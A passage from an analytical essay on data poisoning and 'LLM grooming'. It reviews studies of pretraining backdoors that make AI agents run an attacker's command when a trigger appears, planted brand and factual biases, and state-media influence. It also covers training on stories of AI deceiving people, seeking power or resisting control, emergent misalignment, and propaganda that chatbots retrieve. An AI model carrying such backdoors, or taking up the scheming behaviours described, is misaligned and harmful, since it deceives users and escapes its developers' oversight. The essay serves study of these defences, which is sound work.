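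Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the question of complexity in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Some of these researchers had also worked on the 250-document study, so this is more a continuation than an independent check. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by issuing commands. The planted behavior was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

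The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. When poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and the trigger was ordinary text that might occur in a chosen company's files, the largest agent issued the planted command on 92.7 percent of test prompts containing the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string, the agent did so on 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tasks.

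To calculate these success rates, the researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A behavior that appeared in only 2 percent of attempts could therefore count as a success on nearly half of all prompts. This measure makes sense for a break-in, where one success may be enough, but it is a poor guide to what a typical user would see.

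The quantities were also much larger, since a share of 0.1 percent came to roughly half a million documents. When the team cut this to 2,500, using the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that had reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments measured success differently and the 1.4 percent figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a complicated behavior takes far more poisoned data than a simple one.

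The attack worked better on larger models. With the ordinary-text trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest agent to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test one. Results from three small models are a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger. Developers of large models also increasingly follow the main training with a stage on selected, high-quality text, and nobody knows how that stage would affect a backdoor.

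No published experiment appears to have repeated the pretraining result above 13 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter replication of *Sleeper Agents* didn't test pretraining, because the researchers added the backdoor to a finished model. Beam's training set was also about 90 times as large as the largest one in the 250-document study. In that study, the number of documents needed stayed almost constant as the data grew about twentyfold, which is a good reason to take the pattern seriously, but it may not hold if the data grows another ninetyfold.

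### The decision to publish

A paper showing that an attack is easier than people thought might encourage someone to try it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that publication helps defenders more. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, and developers are more likely to inspect both if they know that very small amounts of poison can work. They also note that the gibberish attack had appeared in earlier research, that they released no code or data, and that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

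Defenders have an advantage because they act after the attacker, provided they can find the poison. That is harder when it is a few hundred documents among billions. Hu and colleagues warn that filters would have to catch nearly all of it, and they put more hope in checking an agent's commands before it runs them, which would not protect a chatbot that only talks. Still, the case for publishing seems right on balance, because developers who believed that the quantity of data protected them would have had no reason to look for small amounts of poison.

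### How many people a trigger could reach

The main weakness of a backdoor for mass destabilization is that users encounter the trigger as rarely as testers do. As an invented example that favors the attacker, suppose a billion people each typed 20 messages a week, and one message in a million contained the trigger. The backdoor would alter 20,000 answers a week, or one for every 50,000 users. If the trigger were a string of characters that nobody types by accident, the number of altered answers would be close to zero.

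A more common trigger would reach more people, but testers would also be more likely to encounter it. If it appeared in one message in a thousand, the backdoor would alter 20 million answers a week, and the chance that 10,000 test questions would all miss the trigger would fall to about 1 in 22,000. To discover the backdoor, testers would also have to notice that the answer was wrong. They would notice gibberish immediately but could miss a plausible falsehood.

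The ordinary-text trigger in the agent experiment partly avoids this problem because the target's own files contain it. It suits an attack on one company, whose computers contain text that few others do. To reach a whole population, an attacker would need a trigger made of text that almost everyone uses, which would no longer keep the planted behavior hidden.

Users also don't have to type a trigger themselves. Anthropic mentions that someone could put one on a website, so that a model breaks down when it retrieves the page. The attack's reach depends on how many assistants fetch the page. Anyone who controls a page that many assistants read can already feed them false claims, so the backdoor would add little to an attempt to change people's beliefs.

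Even people who set off one of these backdoors would not have been persuaded of anything. Someone whose chatbot suddenly produces nonsense will probably start a new conversation or complain, and may trust the product a little less. A planted command can seriously damage a computer without changing its owner's opinions. The experiments are strong evidence that people can tamper with models through their training data, but none measured what users came to believe, and the attacks they tested depend on almost everyone getting normal answers.

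## Poisoning meant to change answers for every user

To affect a whole population, an attacker has to change the answers people get to ordinary questions, without relying on a trigger. A false claim about a well-known company or vaccine then has to outweigh everything else in the training data on that subject. A backdoor avoids this problem because its rare trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, which may be why 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues however much clean text they used. Only a few teams have trained models from scratch to test whether planted text can outweigh the other text on a familiar subject.

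### How researchers measure a planted bias

Researchers could ask a model many questions and read what it writes, but the wording varies and a slight bias might not show. They usually write two competing answers to each question and calculate how probable the model finds each one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, express the comparison as

D = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(planted answer | question)

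where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading the question. If D is negative, the model prefers the planted answer. A comparison of two brands has no correct answer, so the other brand takes its place.

The researchers repeat this for a set of questions that were not in the training data, and count how often the model prefers the planted answer. They then subtract the figure for a clean model:

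shift = share for the poisoned model − share for the clean model

The subtraction matters because a clean model comparing two similar brands will also favor the attacker's choice about half the time by chance.

This method records only which answer is most likely. Suppose a model chose between two answers. If poisoning raised the chance of the planted answer from 49 to 51 percent, the researchers would count a complete reversal, although users would hardly notice. If poisoning raised it from 1 to 40 percent, they would count no change, although many users would now get the false answer. A shift of 10 points therefore doesn't mean that another 10 percent of users are misled.

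### The first bias to survive post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that a bias planted in pretraining data can survive post-training. The team trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with planted text making up 0.1 percent of the tokens. For the test without a trigger, they chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They picked the favored product at random and always planted the wrong answer to the factual comparisons. They used 40 of each pair's 50 questions in the planted text and kept 10 for testing.

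After post-training, the poisoned models still preferred the planted side more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. When the team asked a finished 7-billion-parameter model about the areas of Texas and California, it answered that Texas was slightly smaller, at 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. Both figures are wrong, and Texas is more than one and a half times as large as California.

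The paper reports the size of the shift only in charts, which makes it hard to compare with later results. The team tested this attack at only one poisoning rate. They tried lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked with 0.001 percent of the tokens poisoned. They trained each model on about 5 percent of the data collected for the original version, so there was less other text to counteract the planted text than in a full training run.

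Zhang and colleagues argue that a real attacker could control 0.1 percent of a training set. But they added the planted text directly to the data, so their experiment didn't test whether an attacker could get it there.

### How often planted text reaches the training data

Graf and colleagues studied that step by tracking text that outsiders can leave on web pages they don't own. They inserted the text into saved copies of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl, because posting it on real websites could have harmed the sites or their users. They then ran the pages through the steps the Allen Institute used to prepare the data for Olmo 3.

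About 3.4 percent of the pages had a place where outsiders could add text. On those pages, 71.9 percent of the added text was still there after software had reduced the page to plain text. Of the pages that still contained it, 5.5 percent passed all the filters. The chance that all three things happen for a page picked at random is

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent, roughly one page in 750. (The introduction to the same paper gives 0.15 percent.)

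The filters made the second-largest difference, after the limited number of open pages. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8 percent of the pages, language checks passed 40.4 percent of those, and an automatic quality score passed 47.1 percent of the remainder, which left 5.5 percent of the pages. When the same pages had their original text, 7.2 percent passed. The filters therefore rejected most pages because they were poor, and the planted text made little difference.

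Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a separate test, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims, since a false claim in plain English can survive a change of wording.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents available for Olmo 3. That comparison overstates the threat because it assumes that someone has added text to every page that would accept it, and it counts a whole page as poisoned even though the added passages averaged fewer than 40 words. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead of pages, so the 0.13 percent figure doesn't show that an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of tokens.

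The estimate could also be wrong for commercial models, because it depends on a single, publicly documented filtering process and other developers collect and filter pages differently. The researchers identified open pages from saved copies, which don't show whether a site blocks automated posting, so 3.4 percent may be too high. The estimate also doesn't apply to every route into the data. Another way of adding text to other people's pages failed completely when the researchers tested it, because the text never appeared in the plain-text version of the page.

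### How much bias post-training removes

In the second half of their study, Graf and colleagues measured how planted text in the training data affects a model. They trained separate models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to favor Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the training tokens. They then post-trained every model on clean examples of general conversation and safe behavior.

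These are the average results at the highest poisoning rate:

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after post-training (points) | Part of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining planted a clear bias in models of every size. The largest model preferred the planted brand on 71.5 percent of the test questions, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Post-training then removed most of the bias, even though its examples were not chosen to correct the planted claims. Larger models generally kept less of the bias.

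Even the 2.6 points that remained in the largest model may be partly chance. In the same model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at the lowest poisoning rate, which used a hundredth of the planted text, and 3.3 points at the middle rate. If the planted text had caused the whole remaining shift, more planted text should have left a larger shift. Each comparison also used only 20 test questions. When the planted text looked more like ordinary writing, essentially no bias remained in the two largest models, although the bias after pretraining had been almost as strong as with the original planted text.

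Before post-training, the shift at the lowest poisoning rate was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, so larger models were more affected by a small amount of planted text. Users of a large model released with little post-training might therefore see much more of the bias.

It isn't clear why post-training had such a large effect. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the pretrained models got questions formatted like the planted text, while the finished models got questions formatted like a chat. A model could keep the bias but show it less often in the chat format. The chat result is still the relevant one for an attack on chatbots.

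The findings are also hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model was five times as large and still had a bias after post-training. They saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how well this attack worked. The two teams' data and post-training differed, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Commercial developers post-train their models for much longer, which would probably remove more of a planted bias, but neither team tested that. The evidence that larger models keep less of a bias comes from five very small models, which is too little to assume that the trend continues up to the size of a commercial assistant.

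### Replacing facts that a model already knows

Churina and colleagues tested whether repeated falsehoods in an update to an existing model could replace facts it had already learned. They used versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 simple facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, with a plausible falsehood. They then wrote passages about each fact in the style of news stories, encyclopedia entries and forum posts, and varied the share of passages that contained the falsehood.

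When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time. The rate exceeded 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of the passages were false, and it peaked at about 64 percent in the largest model. The paper's abstract says the rate exceeded 55 percent whenever at least half the passages were false, but the detailed results don't support that.

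False answers replaced correct ones, often suddenly after a long period with little change. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent, so the models did not simply become less certain. Early in the training, they could justify the falsehoods, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. Later the justifications broke down into repetition. When the team asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of the errors were vague and fewer matched the planted claim.

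This is a much harsher test than a model would face in practice. The update consisted entirely of passages about the 52 facts, whereas a developer's update covers many subjects. Almost every web page that mentions the capital of France gets it right, so an attacker would struggle to make 90 percent of the relevant text false. That might be easier for a subject few people have written about. But when the models were trained on equal amounts of text about familiar and specialized facts, the familiar ones changed more, so an obscure fact isn't necessarily easier to replace. The poisoned models also did much worse on a standard test of common sense, which might have alerted a developer, although their scores on a test of truthfulness barely changed.

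A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues found an effect with far less planted text. The team put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient safety website. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the team work, reports that corrupting 0.001 percent of the data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm, and that common tests for medical models did not detect the poisoning. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent.

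The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their percentages are shares of different totals. Churina and colleagues measured false text as a share of the training text about a given fact. The medical team measured it as a share of the whole training set, and a tiny part of that set can be a substantial part of the text about one vaccine. The medical study is the closest of these experiments to real danger, because someone could act on false advice about a vaccine and become ill. But an increase of 4.8 percent is modest and concerns false statements in a single field.

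### The influence of state media

Governments may already be changing chatbots' answers without having planned to. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines news that the Chinese state writes or coordinates for human readers. In a large public training dataset, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, closely matched such material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

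The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on some of this news. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable to the government than the original model's. If the training had no effect, about 50 percent would have been. Its answers also changed in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

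Commercial chatbots show a pattern consistent with this. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China 75.3 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, chatbots' answers in a country's main language were also more favorable to its government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between countries is only a correlation. Censorship removes criticism as well as adding praise, and companies may adjust their models differently for different languages. The training experiment shows that state news can have this effect, but not how much of the difference in commercial chatbots is due to state news.

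The effect could be stronger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million articles from state media, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the available text in a smaller language. Developers can respond by filtering training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects and leaves the official view overrepresented.

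This is the best evidence that text on the web can shift a chatbot's answers for everyone who asks about a subject in a given language. It isn't data poisoning if nobody wrote the news to change a model, although a government that noticed the effect might start to. The effect also required a state that controls much of what people publish in a language. The answers became more favorable to a government, which may mislead people but is much less severe than panic or psychological breakdown.

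### From biased answers to harmful conduct

These experiments changed a model's preference between two brands, its answer to a factual question, its accuracy about medicine or its attitude toward a government. An attack meant to destabilize people psychologically would have to do much more, making the assistant keep misleading or disturbing its users through long conversations on whatever subjects they bring up. Searches of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no public demonstration that text planted on the web can make a finished assistant behave this way. Companies or governments may have run such tests without publishing them.

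The closest published experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a model on stories and articles about misbehaving AI makes it more likely to misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave one of them millions of extra documents, about 1 percent of its training data, in which AI systems deceived people, sought power or resisted control. They then presented each model with thousands of situations and two possible actions, one of which was harmful in this sense. In one situation, the model was designing its own successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to it.

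Before post-training, the extra documents raised the share of harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent. On questions about situations the documents did not cover, the model trained on them and the ordinary model both made the harmful choice 40 percent of the time. After post-training, the model trained on the documents made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one, though some versions trained on them only near the end of training still made more. An outsider who publishes text on the web doesn't control when in training a model will be given it. The documents' 1 percent share was also ten times the highest rate in the brand experiments.

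Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. They reduced harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent in situations the documents did not cover. Most of the improvement survived post-training. Pretraining text can therefore change a model's behavior across many situations. It is unclear why good examples had so much more effect than bad ones, and the difference may not hold for larger models or other kinds of harm. Each test question was also a single choice between two written options, so the results may not carry over to how a model treats a distressed person over several hours.

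Researchers have produced broadly harmful assistants another way, by training a finished model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice. The model sometimes starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes models that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money. This effect is much closer to what an attacker would want, and it weakens the argument that they would have to poison every subject separately.

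But the harm spreads unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model's answers became more harmful the closer a question was, in the model's internal representation, to the bad training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. A model trained on bad medical advice might therefore still behave fairly normally on subjects far from medicine.

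The researchers who ran these experiments also controlled the later stages of training. Hu and colleagues point out that people who only publish on the web don't have that access. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence about insiders than about planted web pages.

Post-training would also be more likely to remove harmful conduct planted through the web than a planted brand preference. Developers train assistants to avoid hurting users, but they have little reason to train them out of recommending a particular printer. This is consistent with experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which planted product preferences survived post-training better than a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. When the trigger appeared, models with that backdoor often produced incoherent text instead of complying. The researchers suggest their models may have been too weak to learn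 such a complicated behavior, so a more capable model might learn it and keep it.

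## False material that chatbots find when they search the web

Text planted in training data takes a long time to reach users, and post-training may remove much of its effect. A false web page avoids both problems if a chatbot finds it while searching for an answer.

LLM grooming means publishing material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) learn it in training or find it by retrieval. These two routes are very different for an attacker and for anyone trying to undo the damage, but writers often conflate them. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, describes grooming as training models to reproduce false claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) includes chatbots that search the web but gives "data poisoning" as another name for the practice.

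### Learned falsehoods and fetched ones

An attacker who wants to respond to events has to use pages that chatbots fetch, because these can change answers within a day, while planted training text has no effect until the next model. A falsehood learned in training stays in the model and can come up even when the chatbot doesn't search. Whether a chatbot repeats a falsehood from a web page depends on the current search results, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Text that chatbots fetch this year may also be in the training data for next year's models.

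To correct a falsehood that a chatbot learned in training, the developer has to train the model further or replace it. Many more people can correct one that the chatbot finds on the web. The site's host can delete the page, the search company can rank it lower, the developer can block the site, or a newspaper can publish an accurate article for the chatbot to find instead. None of this helps people who have already read the false answer and don't ask again.

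Chatbots usually link to the pages they fetch, so researchers can count links to known propaganda sites. A model's answers about where it learned something in training are unreliable. Most of the published evidence on grooming is therefore about retrieval.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a group of pro-Russian websites now called the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by March 2025 had grown to 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the sites publish more than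 3.6 million articles a year.

The group suspected that the network's content was meant more for machines than for people. A speech by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, gives this some support. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the network's operators had it in mind.

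In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33 percent of their answers. Many news outlets reported the figure, and it is still the best-known evidence that grooming works.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring rules, and had chosen obscure subjects. They also thought NewsGuard had confused answers that endorsed a false claim with answers that mentioned the claim to dispute it.

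They then ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) confirmed a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

How often the chatbots linked to Pravda depended heavily on the question. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of the 160 answers to them linked to Pravda. The other five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to them linked to Pravda.

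Alyukov and colleagues explain this with data voids, an idea from research on search engines. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. A chatbot that searches for whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine finds many news reports, but nobody except propagandists has written about 13 laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should have turned up in answers to the broad questions too.

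The number of links to Pravda depended on the chatbot as well as the question. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to it, Grok did so six times, and Copilot gave the other 28 links. A falsehood on the open web therefore doesn't reach all assistants equally, even when they get the same question on the same day.

The data-void explanation fits these results, but it doesn't exclude grooming. A campaign could exploit a data void by publishing thousands of copies of a story on a subject that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues accept this but doubt that Pravda does it, because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western outlets have covered the subject. Their argument about the operators' intent is sensible, but a false answer misleads users whatever the operators intended.

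The test was also small. Broad questions never produced a Pravda link, but there were only three of them, all in English. About a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim presented its sites as one side in a set of "conflicting reports". Readers of those answers may not have believed the story, but they could have thought that the facts were in doubt.

### What assistants told Latvian voters

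Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority and has long been a target of Russian propaganda. In 2025 the investigative outlet Re:Baltica tested five free chatbots there with four questions based on Kremlin messages. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) reports that four of the five chatbots referred to Russian-funded outlets or to sites that spread Kremlin narratives. The test used too few questions to estimate how often chatbots do this.

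A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), followed in November 2026. The researchers work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research center in Riga. They analyzed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The share of answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state was 34.6 percent in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian.

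A Russian-speaking voter was thus more than eight times as likely as a Latvian-speaking one to get an answer that relied partly on such a source. The Pravda network, which had covertly published millions of articles, accounted for only 1 percent of the citations of hostile sources, while openly Russian state media and institutions made up most of the rest.

The rate also didn't rise as the election approached, when a campaign to influence voters would probably have intensified. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages comes mainly from the way assistants choose sources. This conclusion is more persuasive coming from a NATO-accredited center, which might have been expected to find a Russian operation, than it would be from a skeptic. Another possible explanation is that Russia didn't try very hard. Jānis Sārts, who heads the center, says in Daily Baltic's *Sārts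 says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026) that Latvia is no longer Russia's top priority, because information operations can have larger effects in bigger countries.

In Sweden, which also voted in 2026, 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, about three-fifths of the Latvian rate. Sweden's history is very different from Latvia's, so much of the effect seems to come from asking in Russian, which supports the researchers' account. They attribute part of the remaining difference to Latvia's Russian-language media, which Moscow has tried to influence for many years.

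Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which doesn't fit the simple version of the data-void explanation. The reason may be that coverage varies by language. If Latvian and English outlets report thoroughly on a subject but most of the Russian text about it comes from state media, an assistant that searches in Russian will find mainly state media.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found something similar when it audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek by asking them about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and questions worded in Russia's favor led to more of these citations. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, notes that language made only a marginal difference, while the subject mattered a lot. Questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin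 sources far more often than questions about refugees. The audit didn't test Russian, so the small effect of language doesn't contradict the Latvian study.

A chatbot can draw on a hostile source without misleading its users. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, and a chatbot that explains the Kremlin's position may reasonably cite the Kremlin. The assistants' clearer failing was rarely telling voters when a source belonged to a state.

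### Why the audits disagree

A month earlier, the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, had published a far more alarming figure. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of them and Mistral in 71 percent.

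Chatbots can repeat a claim in very different ways. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia had not captured, according to the study. Claude reported the Russian Defense Ministry's announcement, then warned that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. That answer still counts as repeating the claim under the study's categories. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

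Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. The share of all answers that would plainly mislead a reader is therefore

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20  
Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34

These rates are high for false statements about a war, but much lower than 70 percent. The table shows how much the figures depend on the questions and on what the researchers counted.

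| Audit | Questions about | Counted as a hit | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the story | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Well-known and obscure false claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same claims | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
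| Global Disinformation Index | Claims in known data voids | Repeating the claim | 70–71% |
| Global Disinformation Index | The same claims | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6%, by language |

The effect of the questions is easy to express. If a fraction w of the questions falls in data voids, then

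overall rate = w × (rate in data voids) + (1 − w) × (rate elsewhere)

The Global Disinformation Index wanted to find out how chatbots behave in data voids, so it asked only about those, which set w to 1. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues asked about an election that many outlets covered. Alyukov and colleagues mixed questions taken from obscure stories with broad ones, and their figure of 8 percent would have been 12.5 percent with only the obscure questions or zero with only the broad ones. Although none of these figures is wrong, they don't measure the chance that an ordinary user gets a false answer.

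That chance depends on how often people ask about data voids, which only the companies that run the chatbots can measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion users each send a chatbot 20 messages a week, one message in a thousand is about a data void, and the chatbot presents a false claim as true in 20 percent of its answers to those messages. The chatbot would then give 4 million false answers a week. But those answers would be spread over thousands of obscure subjects, and a mass disturbance would require many people to hear the same alarming thing at about the same time.

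Audits that count only citations may also report too low a rate for some assistants. Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so the Global Disinformation Index had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used.

The same study tested giving Claude's search tool a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one answer with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to prove that blocking doesn't work. Other sites may have already repeated the claims, so that blocking the original publishers made little difference.

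### The first hours of a news story

Some data voids last only a day. When a rumor starts, reliable outlets haven't had time to investigate it, so a search finds mostly the rumor. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, written by former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this happening before the 2026 American midterm elections.

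On October 20 a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. NewsGuard reported that by the next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews were all repeating the claim. The AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the alleged misconduct.

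No training run could have worked that fast. Of the cases involving retrieval, this one also comes closest to the conditions for a panic. If a rumor spread that a bank was about to fail, worried customers would ask their chatbots about it before there was a reliable account to find, and an attacker could choose when that happened.

Even so, the chatbots probably played a small part in spreading the accusation. More than 850,000 people watched the video on X in its first day, before the company suspended the account that posted it. NewsGuard asked the chatbots directly whether someone had accused Talarico, and most people who would ask that had presumably heard the accusation already. A chatbot's answer may carry more authority than a social media post, as Brandt argues, but nobody measured whether the chatbots' answers convinced anyone in this case. She also says it isn't clear that Storm-1516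 was targeting chatbots.

### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made up a disease with her team to see whether chatbots would treat it as real. They called it bixonimania and said that blue light from screens caused it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before other experts review them.

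The bixonimania papers contained deliberate, obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgments included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper contained a statement that it was entirely made up. In April 2024, Copilot still called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini explained its cause, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it.

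Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that developers build language models on Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, and that whatever goes into it can come out in an answer. She had expected some kind of human check to catch the preprints. But she also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time, and her experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of training.

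At least some of the planted text must have reached the chatbots, because some of them mentioned bixonimania when the user had described only symptoms, and a model can't guess a name that someone has just invented. In Osmanovic Thunström's conversations, the name came up after the chatbot had gone through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. If a user asks about an unfamiliar medical word, by contrast, a model may make up an answer by guessing the word's meaning from its sound.

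The first answers more likely came from retrieval than from training. For training to explain them, Google and OpenAI, whose models Copilot also used, would each have had to train a new model on the pages and release it between the first posts and April 2024, a few months at most. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so it could find a new page at once without a new model. Later answers could have come from either retrieval or training, because models released in 2025 may have learned from the posts and preprints.

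Turning off a chatbot's web search and describing the symptoms again would help to settle the question. If the chatbot still suggested bixonimania, the model must have learned the name in training. Neither *Smithsonian* nor *Scientific American* describes such a test. Comparing dates would also rule out training for some models, because their training data ended before the posts were planted. The experiment is good evidence that a handful of pages can get a falsehood into chatbots' answers, but weak evidence that anyone poisoned a model.

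People also spread the falsehood. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in an article for the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted the article. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the condition look more credible to the chatbots.

An invented disease starts as a complete data void because nobody else has written about it. A few pages about bixonimania were enough because there was nothing else to find, whereas the same number of pages about diabetes would compete with a vast amount of accurate text. The preprint server has since taken the papers down, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, so a chatbot that searches for the name can find an accurate account.

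### Governments that pay for better answers

A government can also hire a company to make chatbots more favorable to it. Israel's efforts are the best documented, largely because American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department. Governments that work through undeclared agents leave no such record, so the evidence can't show which country does this most.

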